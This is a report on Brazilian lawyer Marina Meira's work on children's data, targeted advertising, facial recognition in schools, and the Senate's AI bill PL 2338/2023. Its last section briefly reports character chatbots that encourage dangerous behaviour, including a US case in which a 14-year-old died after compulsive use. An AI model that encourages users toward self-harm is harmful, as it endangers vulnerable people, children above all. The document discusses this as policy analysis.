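# Marina Meira on AI Regulation and Children's Rights in Brazil

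## Who Marina Meira is and the laws her work starts from

Marina Meira is a Brazilian lawyer who worked on children's rights in the digital environment, first at Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, and then at Data Privacy Brasil, which does research, teaching and advocacy on data protection. Her known texts, from 2020 to 2023, deal mostly with what personal data companies may collect from children, whether they may use it to target children with advertising, and what happens when schools bring in software that relies on it.

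Brazil's Senate received a general bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023, Meira's last year of published work. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill imposes heavier duties on uses of AI that could cause more harm. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the Senate's text also creates a national system of AI regulation and governance, supervised by the ANPD, the country's data protection agency.

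### Career

Meira took her law degree at the University of São Paulo. Her undated staff profile, Data Privacy Brasil's *Marina Meira*, also lists a master's course in science communication and culture at Unicamp and postgraduate study in digital law at UERJ, the state university in Rio de Janeiro. It lists Idec, a consumer protection institute, and Instituto Alana as earlier employers. At Alana, she was on the legal team of the Children and Consumption programme.

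Alana is a non-profit founded in 1994. Its programme deals with children as consumers and the damage marketing can do to them, as Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024) explains. Meira probably worked there around 2020 and 2021, when she co-wrote two works with Isabella Henriques and Pedro Hartung, both of the institute. Both jobs were in consumer protection, which may be why advertising comes up so early in her work.

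She also sat on the children's rights committee of the São Paulo section of the Brazilian bar association and coordinated its working group on children and adolescents in the digital environment. Her Data Privacy Brasil profile lists her as General Projects Coordinator, with a project of her own on accountability and digital civil identity, and the job description does not mention AI.

Nobody seems to have announced Meira's departure from Data Privacy Brasil, so its date has to be inferred from staff lists. In June 2023 she spoke at the United Nations as the organisation's Head of Projects. A study that her colleagues finished later that year lists her as a researcher, not a coordinator, which may mean that her role had changed or only that someone drew up the list loosely. Her name is missing from the full team list in the submission on children's data that Data Privacy Brasil (2024) sent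 to the ANPD in August 2024. It is also missing from the team list in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), the organisation's proposals for amending PL 2338/2023. She therefore left between mid-2023 and August 2024. No record of a later public role is easy to find.

The organisation she left combines a school for data protection professionals, which opened in 2018, and a non-profit research association that worked alongside it until the two merged in 2023. Directors Bruno Bioni, Mariana Rielli and Rafael Zanatta run it. It offers training, certification and consultancy, publishes research and lobbies. It describes its outlook as one of social justice and concern for unequal power. Its papers on the AI bill are informed advocacy.

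### What she signed and what she did not

Five texts carry Meira's name or her voice:

- In 2020, a short piece with Henriques and Hartung on the children's article of Brazil's data protection law and how the market treats it. It appeared in a study of the terms of use of Google's and Microsoft's education services by Lima (2020), *Educação, Dados e Plataformas*.
- In October 2021, a chapter with the same two co-authors, who held that the law forbids microtargeted advertising to children. It is in ITS Rio's *Privacidade e Proteção de Dados de Crianças e Adolescentes* (2021).
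- Also in October 2021, an article with Júlia Mendonça on the legal protection of children's data, for the legal news site ConJur.
- In 2022, a report on Brazil and Argentina by Ferreyra, Henriques and colleagues (2022), *Dados e direitos na infância e adolescência no ambiente digital*. Meira had eight co-authors: Henriques, Júlia Mendonça and Rafael Zanatta, together with Eduardo Ferreyra, Sara Soubelet, Maria Mello, Thaís Rugolo and João Francisco Coelho.
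- On 26 June 2023, an oral statement at UN briefings on Brazil, about AI and other technology in schools.

All four written texts have co-authors, so none can be read as Meira's opinion alone. Her oral statement comes closest to giving her own view. She delivered it in the first person ("My statement is in regards to..."), but Data Privacy Brasil published it as the organisation's oral contribution. It summarised a written submission that Privacy International, Data Privacy Brasil and InternetLab (2023) had made jointly the month before.

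Meira's part in *Contribuição à Tomada de Subsídios sobre Tratamento de Dados de Crianças* (2022) is harder to establish. Data Privacy Brasil wrote the December 2022 document for the ANPD together with the São Paulo bar's children's rights committee. Meira belonged to both bodies. The text cites her ConJur article in its first footnote and draws on the 2021 chapter for its account of why children are vulnerable. According to another footnote, the section on child-protection law largely reproduces the 2022 report. Some of the sentences may well be hers, but the title page names only the institutions, and there is no way to tell which ones she wrote.

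*Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), the organisation's main study of AI rules, is a clearer case. It compared PL 2338/2023 with laws and proposals from abroad. A footnote gives the months Marina Garrote worked on it and the part she mainly wrote. Meira appears only in the staff list, so the study's arguments should not be credited to her. The 2024 submission on children's data has four other named authors: Carla Rodrigues, Eduardo Mendonça, Júlia Mendonça and Rafael Zanatta. The 2025 proposals on the bill are the collective work of a research team that Meira had already left.

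Marina Meira is a different person from Marina Garrote and from Marina Pita, a federal government official who praises the Senate's text in her slides, *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*.

Meira has no known article, interview, podcast or hearing on PL 2338/2023. Four of her five texts are older than the bill, so they could not have discussed it. In the fifth, the UN statement made the month after the bill was introduced, she asked that Brazil regulate AI and give special attention to operations involving children's data, but she did not mention the bill. Readers can only infer her view of its risk categories or impact assessments, starting from the law she was working with.

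### Absolute priority and full protection

Brazilian lawyers who write about children's data tend to start with the 1988 Constitution before turning to data protection law. Article 227 requires the family, society and the State to secure "with absolute priority" the rights of children, adolescents and young people, including the rights to life, health, education, dignity and liberty. It also requires them to protect these groups from neglect, discrimination, exploitation, violence, cruelty and oppression.

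The most important word in article 227 for technology policy is "society", because it includes companies. In their 2022 submission, Data Privacy Brasil and the bar committee concluded that digital businesses must actively protect children and are liable if they fail to act. Article 227 may even require these businesses to give up some of their own interests. This gives campaigners a strong position, since they do not first have to show why a private firm should answer for a constitutional right. But the article is too general to settle which data practices or AI systems violate it, so someone still has to write those rules.

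The Statute of the Child and Adolescent, known as the ECA, followed in 1990. It defines children as people under 12 and adolescents as those from 12 to 17. Article 1 provides for the "full protection" of both, and Article 4 sets out what priority involves, including preference when governments make and carry out social policy. The statute replaced the 1979 Code of Minors, which had approached young people through welfare and correction.

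Under the doctrine of full protection, children hold every human right that adults hold, plus further rights because they are still developing. Lawyers derive two ideas from this. The first is a presumption of vulnerability, so nobody has to prove that a particular child was easy to mislead. The second is progressive autonomy, which means that protection should loosen as a child's capacities grow. The two ideas are in slight tension. A ban that makes sense for a six-year-old may be hard to justify for a seventeen-year-old, and the doctrine alone does not determine the age at which a rule should change.

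### The UN Convention and the child's best interests

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and Brazil ratified it the following year. The Convention defines a child as anyone under 18, so it covers both of the ECA's age groups. Under article 3, courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and welfare institutions must give primary consideration to the child's best interests in any action that concerns children.

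The phrase "best interests" can sound vague, so the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, tried to define it in its General Comment No. 14 of 2013. It gave the concept three functions. It is a right that children can invoke whenever someone takes a decision affecting them. It is also a principle of interpretation, so when a legal text allows several readings, the one that best serves the child should be chosen. Finally, it is a rule of procedure that requires decision-makers to assess the effect on children before they act.

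Data Privacy Brasil and the bar committee went further, interpreting the right to mean that children's interests must always prevail over those of third parties, including commercial interests. The Committee's phrase, "a primary consideration", leaves at least some room for weighing other things. Brazil's constitutional "absolute priority" makes the stricter reading easier to defend there than it would be under the treaty alone, but it is still an interpretation, and companies have good reason to resist it.

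General Comment No. 25, of 2021, applies these rights to the digital environment and affirms that children have a right to the protection of their personal data. By then, many young children in Brazil were online. Zanatta (2025), in *Educação digital e proteção de dados de crianças e adolescentes*, slides for a working group of the Chamber of Deputies, cited survey figures showing that the share of children aged up to two who used the internet rose from 9% in 2015 to 44% in 2024. Among those aged six to eight, it doubled from 41% to 82%. General Comment No. 25 has since become a standard reference. Conanda, the national council for children's rights, drew on it for a 2024 resolution on the digital environment. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) relied on it, along with full protection and ECA Digital, in a reply to a French embassy questionnaire on generative AI. University of Cincinnati's *Kids,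 Clicks, and Rights* dates ECA Digital, the law on children in digital services, to August and September 2025.

### Article 14 of the data protection law

Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, has one article on children and adolescents. Article 14 allows the processing of their personal data only in their best interests. Its sixth paragraph requires information about the processing to be simple, clear and accessible, taking into account the user's physical, sensory and mental characteristics.

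Under the LGPD, anyone who uses personal data needs a legal ground for doing so. Article 7 lists the general grounds, which include the "legitimate interest" of the company or a third party and the protection of credit. Article 11 has a narrower list for sensitive data. Article 14 does not clearly say which list applies to children's data. In 2022 the ANPD opened a consultation on the question with a preliminary study that favoured the wider list in Article 7.

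Data Privacy Brasil and the bar committee wanted the narrower reading of article 14. They used the best-interests principle as a rule of interpretation, arguing that if the article is ambiguous, the ANPD has to choose the reading that protects children most, which means treating their data like sensitive data. They considered legitimate interest the worst possible ground for processing that data because, by definition, it puts somebody else's interest ahead of the child's.

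The ANPD ruled against them in 2023, deciding that either list was acceptable as long as the child's best interests prevailed. Later that year, Júlia Mendonça and two colleagues at Data Privacy Brasil asked the agency to make companies document how they had served those interests, for instance through a child rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a decision will affect children. In its final guide on legitimate interest, the agency asked for a data protection impact report only where someone had already identified a high risk. Data Privacy Brasil pointed out in its 2024 submission that this was circular, because a company would need an assessment to know that the risk was high. The organisation recommended a report for every use of children's data.

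The main example in the same submission was about AI. In 2024 the ANPD issued an interim decision against Meta after finding that the company might be using children's photos, videos and posts to train its AI systems. Meta's privacy policy did not mention children's data or how the company looked after their best interests. The agency held that Meta should have adopted safeguards that could show any such use served the child, and it found none. So article 14 could already apply to the training of AI models while PL 2338/2023 was still in the Senate. But the article covers AI only where personal data is processed, and a system can harm a child without having processed any data about that child.

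## Children's data, advertising and AI in schools, 2021 to 2023

Online advertising relies on personal data, so article 14 applies to it, and advertising was the first subject Meira wrote about at length. In their 2021 chapter for the ITS Rio volume, Isabella Henriques, Meira and Pedro Hartung concluded that Brazilian law, as it then stood, prohibited aiming commercial advertising at children under 12 in any medium and using personal data to target advertising at anyone under 18. Following the British data protection regulator, they defined such targeting as online advertising based on analysing personal data to identify a person's or group's interests and influence what they do.

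### Advertising to children under 12

The argument starts with child development. The brain's emotion and reward areas mature before the frontal regions that control impulses, so young children find it hard to resist temptation. The authors cited the psychologist Yves de La Taille, who held that people cannot think independently of figures of prestige and authority until about age 12, on average. They also cited research from the Federal University of Ceará, which found that children cannot recognise advertising on television until about age six and have trouble recognising it online until about 12.

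These findings matter legally because of three articles in Brazil's consumer protection code. Article 36 requires adverts to be easy to recognise as adverts. Article 37 makes it abusive to take advantage of a child's lack of judgement and experience, and article 39 forbids sellers to exploit a consumer's age-related weakness or ignorance. The authors therefore consider any advert that speaks directly to a child under 12 abusive and illegal. Article 227 of the Constitution supports this reading because it makes companies share the duty to protect children. A 2014 Conanda resolution also supports it, classifying as abusive the practice of directing advertising at children to persuade them to buy something.

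The Superior Court of Justice had also condemned food advertising aimed at children, and in March 2021 the Supreme Federal Court upheld a Bahia state law against advertising in schools. Article 37 condemns adverts that exploit a child's inexperience, so reading it as a ban on all advertising to children under 12 assumes that every such advert does this. That assumption is less plausible for an eleven-year-old than for a five-year-old. Still, a fixed age limit is much simpler to enforce than an inquiry into each advert, and the ECA also defines a child as someone under 12.

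### From children to adolescents

The second ban does not follow from the first, although the authors presented it as a continuation. If people become able to cope with advertising at around 12, the psychology behind the first ban counts against extending it to a 15-year-old. The second ban also has weaker legal support. Article 37 protects children because of their inexperience, and Conanda's resolution lets companies advertise to adolescents if they respect principles such as the adolescent's dignity and stage of psychological development.

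So the second conclusion needs an argument of its own, and the ITS Rio chapter has one. It is about the technique. Platforms build a profile of each user from what the user does and from what software infers. They then send information about that user to advertisers, who bid against each other in a fraction of a second for the chance to show an advert. A teenager may recognise the advert perfectly well and still have no idea why it appeared at that moment. The authors' most striking example was a Facebook memo, leaked in 2017, on the company's ability to detect from posts and photos when a teenager felt insecure, worthless or anxious. They added that impulse control is still developing in adolescence, that profiling can shut vulnerable groups out of opportunities, and that constant personalisation leaves young people less room to experiment and make mistakes. They also cited an estimate that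 teenagers on Instagram see about 420 adverts an hour. (They gave the rate as one every ten seconds, which would make 360.)

Some of this proves less than the authors wanted. The memo shows what Facebook could detect, but not that advertisers used the information or that it changed what teenagers bought. Brain development continues after 18, and the authors thought that data-driven advertising weakens free choice for consumers of any age. The cutoff of 18 comes from the UN Convention's definition of a child and has little to do with the psychology. The second ban would still let a shoe company advertise on a football page that teenagers read, but not target the teenagers by their profiles.

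General Comment No. 25 gave the argument more direct support, because in it the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child told states to prohibit by law the commercial profiling or targeting of children of any age. This advice did not have the force of law, so the argument still depended on showing that article 14 of the LGPD already had the same effect in Brazil. The Committee's text was also not wholly independent of the people citing it, since Instituto Alana and Data Privacy Brasil had both taken part in the UN consultation. According to their 2022 report with the Argentine civil rights association ADC, Alana had asked for a ban on targeting advertising at under-12s, and Data Privacy Brasil for a legal ban on profiling that relies only on children's data. Many other organisations also took part, and the Committee was free to ignore any of their submissions.

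Article 14 is therefore the best remaining basis for the second ban. If a company may use children's data only in their best interests, it has to explain how building a sales profile of a child serves that child. The most likely answer is that advertising pays for free services that teenagers value. Henriques, Meira and Hartung considered this exchange unfair because young people depend on these platforms to socialise and express themselves. Their case is good, although they did not examine whether platforms could fund themselves with untargeted adverts.

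### Parental consent

The 2021 chapter argues that targeted advertising to children is unlawful even with a parent's express and unambiguous consent. The LGPD provides for parental consent to the use of a child's data, but the chapter treats the child's best interests as a separate condition that consent does not satisfy.

The 2022 report by Data Privacy Brasil, Alana and ADC gives a more practical reply, which is that nobody can negotiate a large platform's terms of use, most people never change the default settings, and users cannot switch off ad targeting. People also never enter much of the data in a form. The report distinguishes data that people provide, data that companies observe through cookies or location tracking, and data that software infers from the rest. A parent who agrees to the first kind has little idea what a company will later infer.

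*The protection of personal data of children and adolescents*, a journal article on the ANPD's 2023 ruling, concludes that, under that ruling, consent is only one possible ground for using children's data. Better consent forms could therefore answer this criticism only where companies rely on consent. Data Privacy Brasil proposed improvements to the forms in its 2024 submission to the ANPD. It wanted companies to separate consent from other contract terms and state a specific purpose in plain language. It also suggested oral or video consent where writing is an obstacle, and versions in other languages and in braille.

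Both of Meira's joint works argue that companies have their own duty of care under article 227, which a parent cannot waive. This is their reply to parents who may feel that lawyers are overruling them about their own children.

### Best interests as a procedure

The 2022 report, produced by a year-long study group, examined how far existing law in Brazil and Argentina could restrain businesses that depend on children's data. It adopted the three senses of best interests in General Comment No. 14. The procedural sense, the duty to assess effects on children before acting, has the most practical consequences for a company.

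General Comment No. 14 divides the assessment into two steps. Decision-makers first establish which elements matter in the case, what each means in practice and how much weight it deserves. They then follow a process with legal safeguards, preferably with a multidisciplinary team and with the child taking part.

The Data Privacy Brasil report inferred from this that anyone who processes children's data needs to write a data protection impact report. Without a written record, outsiders cannot tell how a company considered the child's interests, what criteria it used or how it weighed those interests against others. The inference is reasonable but goes beyond its source, because Article 3 of the Convention is addressed mainly to courts, legislatures and public bodies. The report relied on article 227 and General Comment No. 25 to extend the duty to private companies. In the General Comment,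 the Committee recommended that businesses carry out due diligence on children's rights, meaning that they look for possible harm in advance and deal with it.

A company can also follow a procedure, write a careful report and still find in its own favour. A 2005 Argentine statute defines a child's best interests as the fullest simultaneous satisfaction of the child's rights. It lists six criteria, including the child's maturity, the right to be heard, and a balance between the child's rights and the common good. Article 14 of Brazil's LGPD has no comparable list.

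### Collective remedies

Families who cannot protect themselves through consent will also struggle to do so through individual lawsuits. Each family has little to gain and faces a company with far more information and money. The harm also often falls on a group. A company that infers something about 13-year-old girls in one neighbourhood can treat all of them accordingly, even after it has removed their names from the data. The 2022 report therefore called for public bodies and associations to sue on behalf of children as a group. Brazilian law already allows this through article 22 of the LGPD, which permits collective claims, and through a long-established form of public civil action.

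Data Privacy Brasil and its partners described two foreign cases. In one, a Dutch consumer foundation sued TikTok in September 2021 over its collection of children's data. The foundation sought between 1,250 and 1,750 euros for each family, depending on the child's age, and the total could have reached 6 billion euros.

The other case, which failed, is more instructive. In 2020 Hector Balderas, the attorney general of New Mexico, sued Google over its education products. He alleged that the company had used them to collect pupils' locations, browsing histories, YouTube viewing and voice recordings without their parents' permission. The court of first instance rejected the claim because Google's privacy policy, which few parents read, had mentioned using such data to improve its services. The ruling supports the authors' complaint about consent, but it also shows a limit of their remedy, since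 a collective claim does not help much if the law accepts disclosure as an excuse. Article 14's best-interests test might give Brazilian claimants a better chance, but the authors had no Brazilian judgment to prove it. Both of their cases came from rich countries, and they knew of no step that Argentina's children's ombudsman had taken on data protection.

### Adolescents' autonomy and the Latin American agenda

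Another objection is that strict protection can keep adolescents from services they need. The authors took this seriously, partly because Brazilian law is inconsistent about it. The LGPD requires parental consent only for children under 12, whereas the Civil Code treats everyone under 16 as legally incapable of acting alone. A company that applied both rules strictly would make a 14-year-old ask a parent before using an online service about sex education or domestic violence, even if the adolescent feared violence from that parent.

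The Data Privacy Brasil report recommended that adolescents be able to consent for themselves in such cases, and that companies design protections that work no matter who consents. For Argentina, where the data agency has considered a minor's maturity since 2019, the report suggested borrowing from medical law, which allows people aged 13 to 16 to agree on their own to treatment that is not invasive and carries no serious risk.

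This is in slight tension with the 2021 chapter. If a 15-year-old can agree to the use of her data for sex education, why can't she agree to targeted adverts? Meira and her co-authors could best reply that the first use serves the girl's own purposes, while the second mainly serves the advertiser's. That is persuasive, but it means someone else has to judge which of her choices are really hers.

Access was also a pressing issue, as some 3 million Brazilians aged 9 to 17 did not use the internet in 2019. Many phone plans let customers keep using certain apps after their data allowance runs out, which steers poorer children towards the platforms that profit from their data. The authors therefore opposed keeping children offline to protect them. They proposed a forum of Latin American data protection authorities, with experts and civil society groups, and wanted countries to treat General Comment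 No. 25 as binding. They also thought digital rights and children's rights groups should work together more closely.

The agenda includes monitoring activities that are high-risk for children. It was written in 2022, before PL 2338/2023 existed, so "high-risk" does not have the bill's technical meaning. The agenda gives no test for the term, but its examples include school software that governments adopted in a hurry during the pandemic and facial recognition in public places. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with children because developers often train it on adult faces and because children soon outgrow the photos on file. In Buenos Aires, the city government compared faces in and around metro stations with a national list of wanted people. Human Rights Watch found more than 166 people under 18 on the published lists, although the city's justice ministry denied that the data included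 minors. The agenda calls for a complete ban on facial recognition for surveillance, rather than just monitoring.

### Meira's statement on AI in schools

In June 2023, Meira took up the subject of schools herself, at what Data Privacy Brasil described as briefings by the UN human rights office. She wanted to persuade the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and was reviewing Brazil at its 138th session in the middle of that year. She argued that two developments in Brazilian schools were violating children's privacy, which article 17 of the Covenant protects.

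The first was the spread of AI tools in schools across the country without prior risk assessment, safeguards or regard for the fact that children are still developing. She said these tools often need large amounts of personal data and that their biases can lead to discrimination and deepen inequality. The second was that governments looked for the most cost-effective educational technology without checking whether it protected pupils and teachers. Companies benefited from a misreading of procurement law, "as if they didn't profit through the intense harvesting of student data". She seems to be objecting to products that cost schools little or nothing, which officials can easily mistake for gifts.

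Meira asked the Committee to call on Brazil to regulate educational technology and to regulate AI, with special attention to operations that involve children's data. She wanted AI systems in schools to be more transparent and open to audit, formal procurement procedures for contracts with the companies that supply them, and data protection training for teachers and officials. She did not ask for a ban on facial recognition in schools, which makes the statement milder than the 2022 report.

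The joint submission behind the speech covered AI applications and facial recognition in more detail. Data Privacy Brasil's fullest Brazilian example is from the state of Paraná, and appears in its 2024 submission, made after Meira had left. In early 2023, reports emerged of a classroom device called Educatron. Its official purpose was to show multimedia material and make video calls, but it also took attendance by recognising pupils' faces. According to the 2024 submission, the same technology captured pupils' emotions to produce graphs of how a class was doing and to spot behaviour that might be dangerous.

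Supporters of automatic attendance say it saves teaching time. Data Privacy Brasil countered with a 2023 study by the research centre InternetLab, which warned of errors that disproportionately affect women, Black people and LGBT people. InternetLab also found that the municipality of Morrinhos shared records with the local child protection council to register truancy, and the researchers feared that criminal investigators might also gain access to such databases.

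Researchers at the Federal University of Paraná drew on the psychologist Lisa Barrett to argue that facial expressions have no universal meaning. If they are right, a system that labels a pupil "hostile" may be wrong, and the label could follow the pupil for years. The argument about emotions is the strongest part of the case, because it means the software cannot measure what its buyers want. The argument against automatic attendance is more about proportion, since a teacher can call a register in a few minutes without collecting biometric data. Data Privacy Brasil gave no count of errors in Paraná's classrooms, so the size of the harm there is unknown.

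### Children's rights impact assessments

Meira had complained that schools adopted AI without assessing the risks. Her colleagues later told the ANPD that they wanted children's rights impact assessments. These cover more than a data protection report because they consider all the effects a decision may have on children, including on their education, freedom of expression and development. In 2024 Data Privacy Brasil pointed to similar mechanisms in British and Californian law, a Canadian government template for federal officials, and a 2021 review of existing models by the Digital Futures Commission and the 5Rights Foundation.

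The organisation also proposed three questions for judging whether a use of data serves a child's best interests:

- Does it give more substance to a right the child already has, such as the right to education?
- Does the technology create a new and specific risk to the person's dignity or freedom later in life?
- Could the data end up working against the child?

Data Privacy Brasil held that facial recognition in Paraná failed the second and third questions, because of possible discrimination, the use of data for new purposes, and labels that could stay with pupils into working life. It might seem to pass the first question, since more teaching time serves the right to education.

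The questions are useful, but they offer no way to weigh benefits against risks. Almost any digital record creates some new risk, so anyone applying the second question strictly would reject a lot of harmless school software. The organisation's separate demand for a data protection impact report on every use of children's data has a similar problem. It would apply to a village school's homework app as well as to Meta, and small operators might just copy a template. Data Privacy Brasil's answer, which it gave in response to the ANPD's guide, was that only an assessment can show which uses are dangerous.

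A company could also answer all three questions without talking to any children, although under General Comment No. 14 children should take part in such assessments. In an open letter of December 2022, Data Privacy Brasil (2022) and other groups had already asked the ANPD to involve children and adolescents in writing its rules.

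## Risk categories and impact assessments in the Senate, 2022 to 2024

Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, was helping to draft the country's main AI bill while the organization argued with the ANPD over children's data. An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, had passed the Chamber of Deputies in September 2021. It had only 16 articles, mostly principles, with no list of rights or duties and few means of enforcement. Academics and campaigners complained that the deputies had rushed it. In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a Committee of Jurists to write a replacement.

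### The Committee of Jurists and its hearings

The committee had 18 members, including Bioni. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. In 240 days it heard more than 90 people and collected written contributions. Its December 2022 report, *Relatório Final* (Senado Federal, 2022), runs to more than 900 pages and includes a draft law of 45 articles. Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

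People from Data Privacy Brasil also spoke before the commission of jurists. Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes as Data Privacy Brasil's speaker on 29 April 2022, on a panel about grading risks and deciding which are unacceptable. She had already published a chapter on the concept of risk in the LGPD. Pedro Hartung, Meira's co-author, spoke for Instituto Alana the same day, on a panel that covered child protection. Other Senado Federal minutes list Rafael Zanatta as a speaker on the design of a regulator. Senado Federal also recorded Renato Leite Monteiro speaking for "Data Privacy Brasil e Twitter" on transparency and human review.

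Bioni addressed senators on 17 October 2023, when a new temporary committee was examining the bill. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), he argued that a principle such as non-discrimination is useless unless the law also contains procedures for applying it.

Meira is not in the speaker lists for either date. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill's official history, does not name her among the speakers at the hearings from late October 2023 to September 2024 either. She may have attended another hearing or signed a written contribution, but these records do not connect her with the bill.

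### The 2023 study

*Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) compares PL 2338/2023 with four other Brazilian AI bills, the LGPD, a draft data law for policing and about twenty foreign documents. The foreign documents include the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, a Chilean bill, Canadian and American rules, Chinese measures on generative AI, and guidance from the OECD and UNESCO. This is the English edition of the study that credits Meira only as one of eight researchers.

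The three authors found that most of these documents regulate AI according to risk. Mendes had given senators a simple illustration: a spam filter can do much less damage than a facial recognition system that may send someone to prison, so the second needs stricter rules. But "risk-based" covers several quite different ways of regulating, and the study took four of them from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski:

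- Regulators calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, then decide how much is acceptable in return for the benefits.
- Authorities publish an assessment before a project begins so that the public can debate it, as American environmental law requires.
- Regulators score companies or activities and concentrate their inspections on the riskiest, an approach that began in Britain.
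- Companies manage their own risks, with the state mostly in the background.

The study rated PL 2338/2023 "high" on three of these and "average" on the allocation of regulators' resources. PL 21/2020 got three low ratings and one average. The study describes the table as a first mapping, not a conclusive comparison. The table also needs some caution because Bioni had helped write the bill with the best ratings.

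Bioni and colleagues preferred the second model. They wanted AI regulation to borrow from Brazil's existing environmental councils, which have seats for civil society, and from its public hearings on environmental impact studies. Otherwise, in their view, experts and companies would decide among themselves which risks everyone else must accept.

### Rights at every level of risk

Under a law based only on risk, people affected by a system that officials put in the lowest category may have no rights to invoke against it. The jurists therefore gave everyone basic rights, whatever the risk, and added more where a system has serious effects. Bioni and colleagues thought combining rights with risk categories was difficult but workable, and treated the contents of each category as evidence of how much weight a law gives to rights.

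The Senate kept the structure but reduced the number of basic rights. The approved text gives anyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. According to the study, the 2023 version had granted the right to an explanation at every risk level. Someone treated badly by a supposedly low-risk system would therefore have fewer rights to rely on under the approved text.

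### European categories in a Brazilian law

The bill's categories resemble those in EU law. Senator Laércio Oliveira noted the likeness in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, an amendment to the rules on impact assessment, though he thought the bill praiseworthy and necessary. The jurists had expected the criticism and denied that they were transplanting foreign law. In its study, Data Privacy Brasil warned against uncritical copying and even legal "colonization", yet most of the foreign documents it examined came from rich countries. It explained that these were the ones Brazilian media covered most, and that it wanted to see how far Brazil was following them.

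They answered that PL 2338/2023 starts from Brazil's own inequalities. It takes its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil. It also has special rules for AI in the public sector, which poorer people depend on most, and the 2023 version gave vulnerable groups a part in assessing risks. The study still found the bill too reactive and criticised it for leaving collective interests such as work and the environment out of the impact assessment.

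This answers only part of the objection. The Senate kept the definitions of discrimination but let regulators decide when to require public participation, which the authors valued most. Facial recognition also shows why a borrowed category may work differently in Brazil. Mendes cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested through facial monitoring in Brazil were Black. The jurists' draft had required a separate federal law for continuous remote biometric identification in public places. The Senate replaced this requirement with a ban with wide exceptions for the police.

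### Industry's objections and the Senate vote

Businesses complained that the law would cost too much and discourage innovation. At the April 2022 hearing, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for the technology manufacturers' association P&D Brasil, said that excessive duties on low-risk uses could make a technology unviable in industry and damage the economy. He did not oppose risk-based regulation, but he wanted the rules to depend on a system's purpose, so that a driverless vehicle sowing seeds on a farm would face lighter duties than one on a public road.

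In reply to the general complaint, Bioni said that innovation is a marathon, not a sprint, and that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. According to the study, duties proportional to risk also spare most companies the heaviest burdens. Neither Camargo nor Bioni gave a figure for the cost of compliance. The argument about trust is plausible for a hospital system but weaker for a small firm that has to pay for an assessment long before it has any customers. The approved text does provide simplified procedures, and it gives small companies priority access to a sandbox, a supervised test under relaxed rules.

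The Senate had given its temporary committee 120 days to examine the bill, but it took more than a year. Most of the seven speakers at the committee's 1 July 2024 hearing on risk categories came from companies or business associations. Paula Guedes, who co-wrote the study, spoke the next day for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. The committee then failed to vote, which Brasil de Fato attributed to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and to resistance from the right.

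*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the concessions senators made to pass the bill. By July they had dropped the plan for a single enforcer in favour of a system in which the ANPD coordinates existing regulators, such as the Central Bank. On 28 November the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a softer version. At CNI's request, he had removed the rules on mass layoffs and the workers' right to take part in impact assessments. The following week he deleted harm to the democratic process and to the integrity of information from the criteria for adding high-risk uses.

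In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial*, dated 3 December 2024, Data Privacy Brasil supported the rapporteur's text despite the setbacks for workers and called the pressure from powerful industries extremely worrying. The committee approved the bill on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators recorded against. The Senate sent it to the Chamber by formal letter on 17 March 2025.

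### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The approved text begins with a simplified preliminary assessment, in which a company works out how risky its own system is. Under article 12, companies "may" do this before putting a system on the market or using it, but developers of general-purpose and generative AI must. A company that does the assessment voluntarily can get priority when it seeks certification, and regulators may ask to see the result. They can also move a system to another risk category, after hearing from the company, and order a full impact assessment.

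The heavier duties depend on what the system does, so they still apply to a company that skips this step, though it may not realize it. Senator Oliveira's amendment would have made matters worse by requiring an impact assessment only when the company's own preliminary assessment found a high risk. The approved text requires one whenever the system or its use is high-risk.

Article 13 lists the excessive risks, which are prohibited. They include:

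- systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others
- systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities with that aim or effect
- predictions of crime based on someone's personality or past behaviour
- systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material
- illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public authorities
- autonomous weapons
- real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public

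Some of these bans cover less than they seem to. The law does not apply to systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would barely affect the armed forces. Police may use real-time facial recognition in criminal investigations if a judge authorises it. They may also use it to find missing people, to catch someone committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to carry out arrest warrants. Data Privacy Brasil had opposed the technology throughout 2024.

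Zanatta and Rielli thought the ban on inducing harm would cover chatbots that imitate characters and encourage dangerous behaviour. They mentioned an American case in which a 14-year-old died after compulsively using such a chatbot. Their reading is possible, but a company could reply that it designed the product to entertain. The clause on exploiting vulnerabilities would probably be a better basis for a case, since it also covers unintended effects.

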